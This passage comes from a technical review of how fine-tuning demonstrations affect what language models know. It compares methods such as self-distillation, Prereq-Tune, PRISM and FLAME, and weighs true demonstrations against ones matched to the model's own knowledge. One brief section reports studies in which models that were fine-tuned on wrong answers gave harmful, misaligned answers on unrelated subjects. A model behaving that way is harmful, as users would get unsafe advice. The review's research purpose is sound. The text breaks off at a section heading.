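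The experiment does rule out a habit that spreads to all questions equally. The test with meaningless labels narrows the possibilities further. Training the model to answer questions about "Bergadena" with an identifier-like label gives it no practice in naming plausible countries, yet performance fell by 41 points, slightly more than after training with real countries. If a habit is responsible, it must be broader, such as giving town-like names whatever sort of answer the training data gave them. The wrong answers would help distinguish such a habit from interference. A model with the habit should often answer questions about real cities with labels, while under interference the wrong answer for Milan should tend to match the answers of the new names closest to it.

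The experiment is also limited because, as noted earlier, it tests only for lost answers. Kaplan and colleagues set aside errors that come from gaps in pretraining, but the behavior cloning argument was mainly about those gaps. It gives no strong reason why a model should forget an answer it had learned, such as Milan.

A model trained on identifiers might therefore keep all its knowledge of real cities and still be just as likely to make up a country for an unfamiliar town. Every training example in both conditions had an answer, so neither condition trained the model to abstain. To test whether training encourages guessing, researchers could start with a model that sometimes abstains, train it on one type of name or the other, and then ask it about obscure and non-existent towns. If it stopped abstaining in both conditions but lost known answers in only one, guessing and interference would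 be separate effects of the same training data.

Interference between stored facts does not predict the selective abstention that Kang and colleagues produced by changing the labels of unfamiliar examples. Overconfident errors can also arise without any demonstrations of guessing, since *How do language models learn facts?* reports that they appear at the same time as knowledge when a model learns from biographies. Gekhman and colleagues found that long training did less harm when the unknown answers were replaced with "I don't know". This result fits both explanations, because the replacement removes both the new facts that could interfere with old ones and the guesses that the model could imitate.

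Interference is the best supported of the three explanations for lost answers, at least for a small model and one type of question. Learned guessing remains the more plausible explanation for unfounded answers, and the identifier experiment provides little evidence for or against it. A developer may therefore need two remedies. Methods such as self-distillation or freezing part of the network can protect what a model knows about Milan, but they don't alone teach it to abstain when someone asks about Benedict.

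## Training methods that limit the damage

Developers who keep unfamiliar facts in their demonstrations can still change how the model learns from them. Early stopping does this, but it also cuts short training on everything else in the dataset. Some other methods teach the task while keeping the model from learning the unfamiliar facts, which suits developers who only want it to follow instructions. Others let the model learn the new facts while preserving those it already knows.

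### Training only the attention layers

Kaplan and colleagues used the same mixture of known and unknown facts as before to train only the attention layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, or only the feed-forward layers, where the model seems to store many of its facts. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
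| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 15 points more of its held-out knowledge than with standard SFT. The method also takes less compute because it updates fewer weights.

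Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, whichever weights it uses to learn them. When they trained only some of the feed-forward matrices, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and scored 88.3% on held-out ones, both between the two extremes. They report that training the whole attention block in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to limit training to a single type of attention matrix to prevent it. They give no figures for this, so a developer with a larger model would have to test which weights to freeze.

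The experiment measured only whether the model lost answers it had known before training. The model also trained on 8,000 questions that it could not answer, each paired with a confident reply. Since it could not memorise the replies, it could best lower its loss by making the kind of blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe. Attention-only training might therefore preserve what a model already knows but still teach it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

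### Teaching the facts before the task

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, try to remove the reason for guessing by supplying the missing facts first. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two separate sets of LoRA weights, called adapters:

1. Break the demonstrations into single statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", and reword each one 15 times.
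2. Train a "knowledge" adapter on these statements.
3. Freeze it and train a "skill" adapter on the demonstrations. The model now has the facts it needs to write them.
4. Discard the knowledge adapter and use the base model with the skill adapter alone.

The skill adapter is trained with a knowledge adapter in place, but after the last step it has to work with the base model's own knowledge. To encourage this, the researchers invented people and made five versions of the facts about each. One version might give only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only her birthplace. The target biography changes to match, so the skill adapter can reproduce it only by drawing on whichever knowledge adapter is present.

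In a separate test, one knowledge adapter stored the fact that Mira Telka, an invented person, was an astrophysicist, and another stored that she was an architect. On questions like this, the model's answers matched the knowledge adapter in use about 95% of the time, even though the skill adapter had never trained with either one.

The researchers then compared biographies of real people written by versions of Llama 3 8B.

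| Training | Share of claims that are true | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on real people | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| SFT on well-known real people only | 41.2% | 15.4 |
| SFT on invented people | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Prereq-Tune on invented people | 45.3% | 16.0 |

Multiplying the columns gives roughly 6.8 true and 14.0 false claims per biography for ordinary SFT, and 7.2 true and 8.8 false for Prereq-Tune. Prereq-Tune therefore improved accuracy by reducing false claims without reducing true ones. Gains were smaller on descriptions of medical subjects (69.9% to 74.4%) and on short PopQA questions (46.4% to 47.9%).

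The models in the last two rows were trained on the same invented data and differ mainly in whether they learned the facts before the task. This supports Schulman's argument that demonstrations do harm when the model lacks the facts behind them. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers trained the SFT model with settings that suited Prereq-Tune. Part of the gap may also come from interference between invented people and real ones, since removing the knowledge adapter would undo that interference.

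Liu and colleagues also made the only direct measurement of unfounded answers for any of these methods. They left some invented facts out of the knowledge adapter and trained the skill adapter to answer "I don't know" to questions about them. The Prereq-Tune model abstained on 85.6% of real questions it could not answer, compared with 85.3% for a model trained by relabelling real unknown facts. It wrongly abstained on 33.6% of questions it could answer, compared with 35.5% for the relabelling model. Prereq-Tune therefore gave almost no protection against unfounded answers beyond what relabelling provides. Some of the false claims it removed from biographies were presumably unfounded, but the biography score does not distinguish these from errors caused by lost facts.

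The method takes a lot of work. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the invented data, though Llama 3.1 70B worked about as well. For biographies, they trained ten knowledge adapters, one on statements and one on passages for each of the five versions.

### Softening the training on doubtful claims

A milder approach is to keep training on every fact but make the model less certain of the doubtful ones. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, took user prompts with answers written by DeepSeek-V3, extracted the factual claims and gave each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. A sentence that depends on an earlier, riskier one inherits its score. The training loss is

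$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{fact}}} \sum_t \alpha_t \left[-\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token, *N*_fact is the number of tokens in factual claims, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *α*ₜ is the risk score wherever the penalty applies and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary loss pulls *p*ₜ towards 1 and the new term pushes it down.

If *λ* is 0.1, the value the researchers prefer, the risk is 0.4, and half of all tokens are in factual claims, the two forces balance at *p* = 1/(1 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.4), or about 93%, so the model still learns to state the claim, but slightly less confidently.

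The penalty applies only if the demonstrated token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after multiplying its probability by one minus the risk. At a risk of 1, that product is zero, so the penalty never applies to the riskiest claims.

The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The small gain for Qwen3 4B may be due to chance, since two of the other three values of *λ* that the researchers tried on it gave lower scores than ordinary SFT. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 50.7 to 47.7.

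These tests show little about knowledge stored in the weights. Two of them supply retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether an output agrees with a supplied text. The risk score also measures how well supported a claim is, not whether the model knows it. "Benedict is in Hubbard County" is well supported, so it would get a low score even for a model that doesn't know it and could learn to guess from training on it. Developers would also have to pay to extract and score claims across the whole training set.

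### Learning the facts with a frozen teacher

If the new facts are wanted, freezing the weights that store them defeats the purpose. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation instead, in which a model learns while staying close to an earlier copy of itself:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of it, called the teacher.
3. Continue training the original, called the student, on known and unknown facts together, and add a penalty when its probabilities differ from the teacher's.

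The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\; \text{mean over tokens of } \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{teacher}}}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{student}}}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

where *z* stands for a model's scores for the possible next tokens and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The temperature *τ* controls how much the penalty concentrates on the likeliest tokens. The KL divergence between distributions *P* and *Q* is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over all tokens. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. Kaplan and colleagues set *λ* to 1 and *τ* to 0.5.

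It may seem odd that the student can learn anything new while imitating a teacher that doesn't know it. Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a 60% chance of being in Italy, 30% in Spain and 10% in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. With *λ* and *τ* both equal to 1, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the training answer's:

| | Italy | Spain | Greece |
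|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Student | 30% | 15% | 55% |

Greece is now the student's most likely answer, so the fact counts as learned. Ordinary SFT would keep raising the probability of Greece towards 100%, and each increase also changes the answers for similar names such as Milan. With *τ* at 0.5, the probability of Greece settles at about 61%. If the student sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still name another country about four times in ten, so the accuracy score may overstate how securely the fact has been learned.

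In the experiment, accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 90.8% with self-distillation, about two points below its peak, whereas standard SFT lost 15 points. The student learned 93.4% of the new facts, slightly less than the 94.6% under standard SFT. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% for standard SFT. The gain was even larger on MaybeKnown facts, where the smallest model got 58% correct instead of 43%, but self-distillation made no real difference on WeaklyKnown facts.

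The teacher must be a copy of the model frozen at the right point in training. A copy frozen before any fine-tuning slowed learning and protected known facts least, perhaps because it had not learned the format. After the first epoch, the later a copy was frozen, the less it protected known facts. Self-distillation also requires memory for a second model and an extra pass through it for every batch.

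### Why limiting weight changes did less

A simpler idea is to penalise changes to the weights themselves. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods on the same data and reported the results for each at its best setting.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
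| EWC (protects the weights that matter most to old tasks) | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Strengthening EWC raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EWC, which needs pretraining data to find the important weights. The researchers had no access to that data and used a sample of known questions instead.

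Their explanation is that a distance penalty depends on the size of a change, not on its effect. In the associative memory described earlier, storing a country for Bergadena and storing one for a random identifier can require equally large changes, but only the first changes the memory's output for Milan. Self-distillation limits changes in the scores of competing answers, where the interference appears.

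Another experiment, with 10,000 invented town-like names, supports this. The loss of known answers was about 3 points when the penalty applied only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but about 10 points, the same as with standard SFT, when it applied to 76 random tokens. The method evidently works by preserving the balance among plausible answers.

### A test on ordinary instructions

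Real demonstrations mix facts with advice, explanation and style. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, which uses another language model to compare each reply with a reference answer.

| Training | Replies preferred (epoch 4) | Known facts before training | After training |
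|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Both remedies preserved more knowledge, but attention-only training seems to have made the replies less helpful. Self-distillation's two-point advantage in helpfulness is within the noise, since the untrained model's score varied by that much between runs. The factual test has only 229 questions, so the gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is 13 answers.

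After three epochs, standard SFT scored 86.9% on the same questions, higher than the final score of either remedy. Its score fell to 80.3% in the fourth epoch, when its replies scored best. A developer who stopped after the third epoch would have kept the facts but might have given up some helpfulness. Neither remedy needed labels for known and unknown facts in this test, so both were much easier to apply than in the controlled experiment. Like the other tests by Kaplan and colleagues, this one measured only lost answers.

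### Keeping a new word from spreading

Sun and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce priming. Surprising words cause the most priming, so one method is to make them less surprising. A language model rewrites the passage to include intermediate steps, called stepping stones, that lead up to the keyword. For example, a text linking joy with vermilion might first describe joy as warm, then as a bright red.

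They applied stepping stones to the four passages that caused the most priming for each of the 12 keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original passages. In PaLM 2, stepping stones reduced priming more than ordinary paraphrases or adding the passage's logical consequences did. The method requires checking every text for improbable words and rewriting the texts that contain them.

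The researchers found the other remedy by accident. Earlier research suggested that a model needs only its largest weight changes to perform a new task. Keeping just the top 15% preserved what PaLM 2 had learned, but it also preserved the priming. When the researchers instead discarded the largest 8%, the model still remembered the passage, but the median priming score fell by 96%. A score of 60 would drop to 2.4, where 1 means no priming. The model did not get worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Discarding the largest 4% had only a mild effect.

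The passage must be stored redundantly, since the model could recall it from either the largest weight changes or the rest. It is unknown why priming depends so heavily on the largest changes. The method takes little computation because it only requires ranking the weight changes. However, most of the evidence comes from teaching a model one passage at a time, and thousands of facts might need the same weights. Sun and colleagues did not test whether either remedy preserves answers to ordinary factual questions or makes a model abstain.

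### Mixing in unrelated text

Replaying old training examples is a standard defence against forgetting. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) found in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* that text unrelated to the old facts sometimes works better. They trained models on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until the models could recall all of them, then trained the models on something else and tested the original facts again.

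Training on a second set of facts did the most harm on average, reducing recall of the original TriviaQA facts from 100% to 39.8%, compared with 57.9% after training on chat, code or mathematics. However, the type of task did not reliably predict the loss, since training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems reduced recall to 9.4%.

The researchers explain forgetting with the slopes of the two losses. If *L*_A is the loss on the old facts and *L*_B the loss on the new data, one small training step with learning rate *η* changes the old loss by approximately

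$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; \nabla L_B \cdot \nabla L_A$$

The model forgets old facts when their gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient on the new data, because a step that helps with the new data then hurts the old facts. Extra text could help by moving the model to parameters where the two gradients conflict less, or by changing the direction of the updates in the second stage. This is only an intuition, because the gradient on the old facts is close to zero once the model has fully learned them.

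The paper's method, REMIX, adds random word sequences to the first stage and generic pretraining text to the second, using two added examples for each original one. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 random pairs of eight-character strings that the models still recalled.

| Text added to stage 1 | Text added to stage 2 | After learning other facts | After chat, code or mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
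| None | None | 13.5 | 38.9 |
| Random words | None | 28.8 | 77.9 |
| Generic text | None | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| None | Random words | 2.1 | 28.8 |
| None | Generic text | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| Random words | Generic text | 53.2 | 60.8 |

Replaying a tenth of the old facts gave 41.6% after the model learned other facts, so REMIX did better without the old data. But REMIX tripled the training examples in each stage, and some mixtures made forgetting worse. An analysis of the layers suggests that the successful mixtures led the model to store facts earlier in the network and in more places.

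All of these facts came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and the tests measured only whether the model kept them. A developer who wants to protect knowledge the model gained in pretraining can't add random words to that finished stage, and so can use only the second half of REMIX. In the fifth row, that half doubled recall after the model learned other facts but reduced it after the model trained on chat, code or mathematics.

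## Should demonstrations be true or match what the model knows?

Developers can also change the demonstrations instead of the training procedure, but they then need a rule for which claims to include. A fact-checker would keep every true claim, including the location of Benedict. A developer following the imitation argument would keep only claims that the base model already holds, meaning claims it reliably produces under a stated test. Becker and colleagues treat truth and knowledge as independent properties, because a base model can lack a true claim or hold a false one.

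### Four kinds of claim

| Claim in the demonstration | True? | Does the model hold it? | What training on it is likely to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind | Yes | Yes | To answer from stored knowledge |
| Benedict is in Hubbard County | Yes | No | This one fact, after enough training, and perhaps a habit of guessing |
| Blood type influences personality | No | Yes | To repeat a myth with more confidence |
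| The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid | No | No | To contradict what it knows |

The blood type example assumes that the model learned the myth during pretraining. Under both rules, the claim about Holmes is kept and the one about Madrid is rejected. A fact-checker would also keep the claim about Benedict and remove the blood type myth, while matching the model's knowledge would mean removing the claim about Benedict and keeping the myth.

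A model may lack a claim because it has no settled answer or because it has a conflicting one. PaLM 2-S had no settled answer about Benedict, so training only had to add one. A model already has an answer about the Eiffel Tower, which training must override. True claims can also conflict with a stored answer when the model has learned something false.

### The FLAME pilot study

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, compared more accurate demonstrations with ones closer to the model's own knowledge. They showed Llama 2 7B biographies of five people written by a larger chat model, then had it write ten biographies of each of 495 other people. Llama did this twice, once from its own knowledge alone and once with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages as well. The fine-tuning prompts asked for a biography without including the passages.

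The researchers fine-tuned the base model on each version and tested it on 183 other people. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The claim counts are averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with examples in the prompt | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
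| The same, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring the more accurate of its own biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with retrieval to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the biographies much more accurate, yet training on them produced a less accurate model. But the SFT gap is only 2.2 points and comes from about two extra false claims per biography, with no loss of true ones. The paper's introduction calls the model "significantly less factual", but the table has no error bars. Training on Llama's own text did not help either, and that model scored slightly below the base model.

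The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of unknown facts. Judging by the scores for the people in the test set, nearly half of the claims written with retrieval were still false, and Llama presumably already knew some of the true ones. Lin and colleagues did not sort the claims by whether the model knew them, and say only that unknown information is the likely cause.

The 18-point gap between the two DPO models is harder to dismiss, but their training pairs differed in more than familiarity. One model was trained on pairs of Llama's own biographies ranked by FActScore, so it learned directly from differences in accuracy. The other was trained on pairs in which the retrieved version always won, which made Llama's own text less likely, including anything it had got right. That second model also wrote about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the first, which gave it more chances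 to be wrong. The gap is therefore strong evidence against always preferring the retrieved version, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar facts in general.

### The case for accuracy alone

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give a reason to expect the opposite result. They suggest that writers who are accurate on one subject tend to be accurate on others, and that their texts share features such as a formal style. A model could learn to represent these writers as a "truthful persona". If true demonstrations move a model towards that persona, they should make it more truthful on every subject, whether or not it already knew the facts they contain.

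They fine-tuned Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 164 test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, including those to 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
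|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on true answers had a large effect on unrelated questions, but some of it could come from the model learning to answer "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions have a false premise, so "no" is often right. On the other benchmark, training on true answers produced a gain of about five points, well within the margin of error of about ten, while training on false answers caused a clear loss. The evidence for transfer is therefore stronger for the harm from false demonstrations than for the benefit of true ones.

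The TriviaQA result matters most for choosing demonstrations. Training on TriviaQA's accurate answers lowered truthfulness by about 15 points, so accuracy alone was evidently not enough to keep the model truthful. Joshi and colleagues had included the dataset as a control and expected no such change, because trivia questions rarely have popular false answers and so reveal little about who is truthful. They also limit their hypothesis to falsehoods that appear in the pretraining text and exclude ones the model makes up, so it applies to the blood type myth but not to a guess about Benedict.

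Later work suggests how a model could recognise a truthful source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences that each stated two facts. With probability *ρ* both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first answer which kind of sequence it is reading predicts the second one better. With many possible answers, this lowers its loss on the second answer by

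$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 0.69 if half of the sequences are true but only about 0.06 if 99% are. The networks first memorised the facts and later learned to tell true contexts from false ones by comparing each stated answer with the stored one.

If fine-tuning relies on the same comparison, a true demonstration signals a truthful source only when the model already knows the fact. A model with no stored answer about Benedict can't recognise "Hubbard County" as correct, and one that has learned the blood type myth would treat a correction as false. Under the persona hypothesis, demonstrations should then be both true and already known to the model.

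The signal seems weak in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A single persona may also be too simple an explanation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general and subject-specific directions for truth in models' activations, and the subject-specific ones changed the models' output more effectively.

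There is more evidence that false demonstrations do damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on incorrect advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. The effect varies by model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), six of 12 models became less truthful on TruthfulQA whether they were trained on flawed code or flawed medical data, while four did not become less truthful with either dataset. Developers therefore have good reason to keep false claims out of demonstrations, but these results don't show that every true claim should be included.

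### Honesty and truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true. Demonstrations matched to the model's knowledge train it to be honest, and fact-checked ones train it to be truthful. A model that repeats the blood type myth because it believes it is honest but not truthful. If it writes "Hubbard County" with no basis for it, the model is not being honest, even though the statement is true.

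However, this kind of guess is not a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. A model that has no belief about Benedict can't contradict one. Training a model to guess may have different side effects from training it to contradict its beliefs.

Researchers also have to find out what a model believes, and their tests can give conflicting results. Gemma 2's output suggested a false belief about who makes the Volvo B58, while the probe suggested a true one that the model failed to express. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational meaning when researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. A developer who tests only a model's outputs matches demonstrations to those outputs, which may differ from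 what the model has stored.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a model's wrong answer to an ordinary trivia question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief. If so, the two rules conflict mostly over true claims that the model doesn't know.

### A false belief, a half-known fact and a medical answer

Suppose a demonstration correctly states that blood type has no influence on personality, but the model consistently repeats the myth that it does. A filter based on recall, such as the one Becker and colleagues use, would remove the demonstration because it contradicts the model's answers, so fine-tuning would not correct the myth. This seems a clear reason to put truth first, although training a model to contradict its own answers may have drawbacks.

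Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless-in-content answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The less the model had believed the answers beforehand, the more often it later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Very wrong answers differ from mild ones in other ways too, so the researchers also trained models on false versions of 12 recent events. For each event, one set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false claim, and the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. For 11 of the 12 events, training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment. Models that stated the false claim while still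 representing the true one internally were the most misaligned.

They argue that a model cannot distinguish a true correction from a falsehood if the correction contradicts what the model believes. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because all their contradictory answers were false. Disbelief may also not be the whole explanation, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. Corrections can also damage other knowledge. In *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), GPT-2 models lost more of their old facts as the number of conflicting new ones rose from 10 to 1,000. A developer should still correct the myth, preferably with an explanation of why it is false, and then check that the model's related answers have changed too.

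A half-known fact, such as the capital of Toledo District for PaLM 2-S, is an easier case. Strict matching would discard the demonstration, but a developer should normally keep it, because training on such facts gave some of the best results in the experiments described earlier. The risk is that a model trained to state half-known facts without hedging may not express doubt about the ones it still gets wrong. Those experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

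In medicine, leaving something out can cause harm. Suppose a pharmacist's demonstration lists three warnings about combining two drugs, and the model knows only two of them. If the developer deletes the third, the model learns to give an incomplete list that looks complete. A patient who relies on that list could miss a danger, even though every warning in it is true and matches what the model knows.

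Medical benchmarks suggest that this concern is realistic. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and most of those errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026) found some harm from omission in all six models it tested, while harm from wrong statements was low in four of them. The Opus model that did the scoring was also one of the models tested, so the ranking of models deserves some caution.

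The right threshold for including a doubtful claim therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose omitting a correct warning does nine units of harm and including a false one does one unit. If the warning has probability *p* of being correct, omitting it does 9*p* units of harm on average and including it does 1 − *p*, so including it is better whenever *p* exceeds 10%. If both errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. This calculation supports mentioning a possible interaction, but not stating it as certain.

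It also doesn't follow that the developer should keep the pharmacist's third warning in the training data. Patients will ask about thousands of other combinations, and training on this warning helps them only if the model learns to recall real warnings. If it learns to invent plausible ones instead, the training harms them.

### Three ways out

The most cautious choice is to keep only claims that are both true and known to the model. This excludes myths as well as facts that the model would have to guess. It also prevents demonstrations from correcting a false belief, and it reduces coverage, as Becker and colleagues found. It suits demonstrations that teach format or style, where a missing detail matters little, but is poorly suited to the pharmacist's answer.

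Developers can instead supply the missing facts, either by teaching them before the task, as Liu and colleagues did with a separate adapter, or by putting a document in the prompt during both training and use. The FLAME pilot did neither. Llama had the passages when it wrote the biographies but not when it was trained on them. If the passages had stayed in the training prompts, the model could have lowered its loss by using the passages instead of guessing. Putting documents in the prompt looks promising for medical questions, since the systems with the lowest error rates in *First, do NOHARM* retrieve clinical documents, but it depends on the system finding the right document.

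The remaining option is to keep the claim but express uncertainty about it, or replace it with "I don't know". A demonstration could give the two warnings the model knows and add that there may be others, which a pharmacist can check. That answer is both true and honest for a model that doesn't know the third warning. The uncertainty has to match the gaps in the model's knowledge, because refusals placed at random did not teach Llama 2 when to abstain. A larger base model may know all three warnings, and the same demonstration would then teach it to withhold one. Developers therefore have to redo this work for every new base model, as they do when they filter out unknown claims, whereas a fact-check remains valid for all of them.

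## Demonstrations written by the model itself

A developer can have the base model write the answers in the demonstrations, which matches them to the model's knowledge without testing every fact. PaLM 2-S never named Hubbard County when asked where Benedict is, so a demonstration it wrote would not contain that fact. The method takes little work and adapts automatically to each new base model.

### Where self-written answers go wrong

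Becker and colleagues point out two weaknesses of demonstrations written by the model itself. First, the base model may invent an answer, as PaLM 2-S did when it placed Benedict in Louisiana. A demonstration with that answer still teaches guessing, and the answer is now false as well. Second, the model may hold a false belief. When they asked Qwen 3 4B ten times, in five different wordings, what share of the universe's matter is dark, it answered 27% every time. The right figure is about 85%, and 27% is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The model also attributed lines from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times.

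Invented facts tend to change from one sample to the next, so a developer can often detect them by sampling repeatedly. This doesn't work for false claims that the model produces consistently. A model-written answer may also leave out facts from the human answer that the model had learned.

Training on such answers should do less harm than it seems to at first. If a model gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*), a training step on *y* moves the weights along the gradient of ln *p*(*y*). Averaged over answers drawn from the model itself, this is

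$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \ln p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If the model names Louisiana 30% of the time and Texas 20%, its own answers contain them in the same proportions, and the pushes cancel. So self-written answers neither add facts nor correct errors on average. The result requires many samples, drawn without any selection and from the same prompt that the model is trained on. With a single sample per prompt, training reinforces whichever guess came up.

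Selecting a model's outputs by their final answers can also reinforce false claims in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with RL on factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. They collected false claims from reasoning that led to correct answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. Training increased how often the models picked the false claim by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions they had not trained on. On TriviaQA, the increase was about the same for claims the model had retracted later in its reasoning. The experiment shows that models can learn their own false claims, although it used RL rather than SFT, and picking an option is easier than stating the claim unprompted.

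### How FLAME works

After their pilot study with biographies, Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to apply the same idea to ordinary instructions. They started with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts and their human-written answers.

1. A version of the model fine-tuned on the human answers judges whether each prompt needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It classed 1,013 prompts as factual and 2,187 as not.
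2. The prompts that need no facts keep their human answers.
3. For each factual prompt, a search model finds the five most similar prompts in the set. The base model sees these with their human answers and writes ten answers to the new prompt.
4. The base model is then fine-tuned on the human and self-written answers together.
5. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and rates how well each answer follows the instruction, from 1 to 5. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO.
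6. For factual prompts, a separate scorer measures the share of correct claims in each answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a second pair, unless their ratings from step 5 differ by more than 0.5.

The model classifies the prompt "Do you have any information about the Commodore 64?" as factual and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon as non-factual. FLAME therefore keeps the human-written story. For the Commodore question, it discards the human answer and has Llama write ten of its own, guided by human answers to five similar questions.

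The preference stage uses new prompts. Suppose one of them also asks about the Commodore, and the four answers get these invented scores:

| Answer | Correct claims | Instruction rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4.0 |
| B | 60% | 4.3 |
| C | 80% | 3.7 |
| D | 75% | 3.3 |

Answer B, perhaps a long one with several wrong details, ranks above D in the ordinary pair but below A in the factual pair. Without the factual pair, training would only make answers like B more likely.

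The factual scorer splits an answer into claims and checks each one against ten Wikipedia passages, so this stage uses outside evidence even though the model wrote all the text. Choosing among the four answers can discourage a false claim only if at least one of them avoids it. The scorer is also rough, since its ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking by human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement.

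### Results for Llama 2 70B

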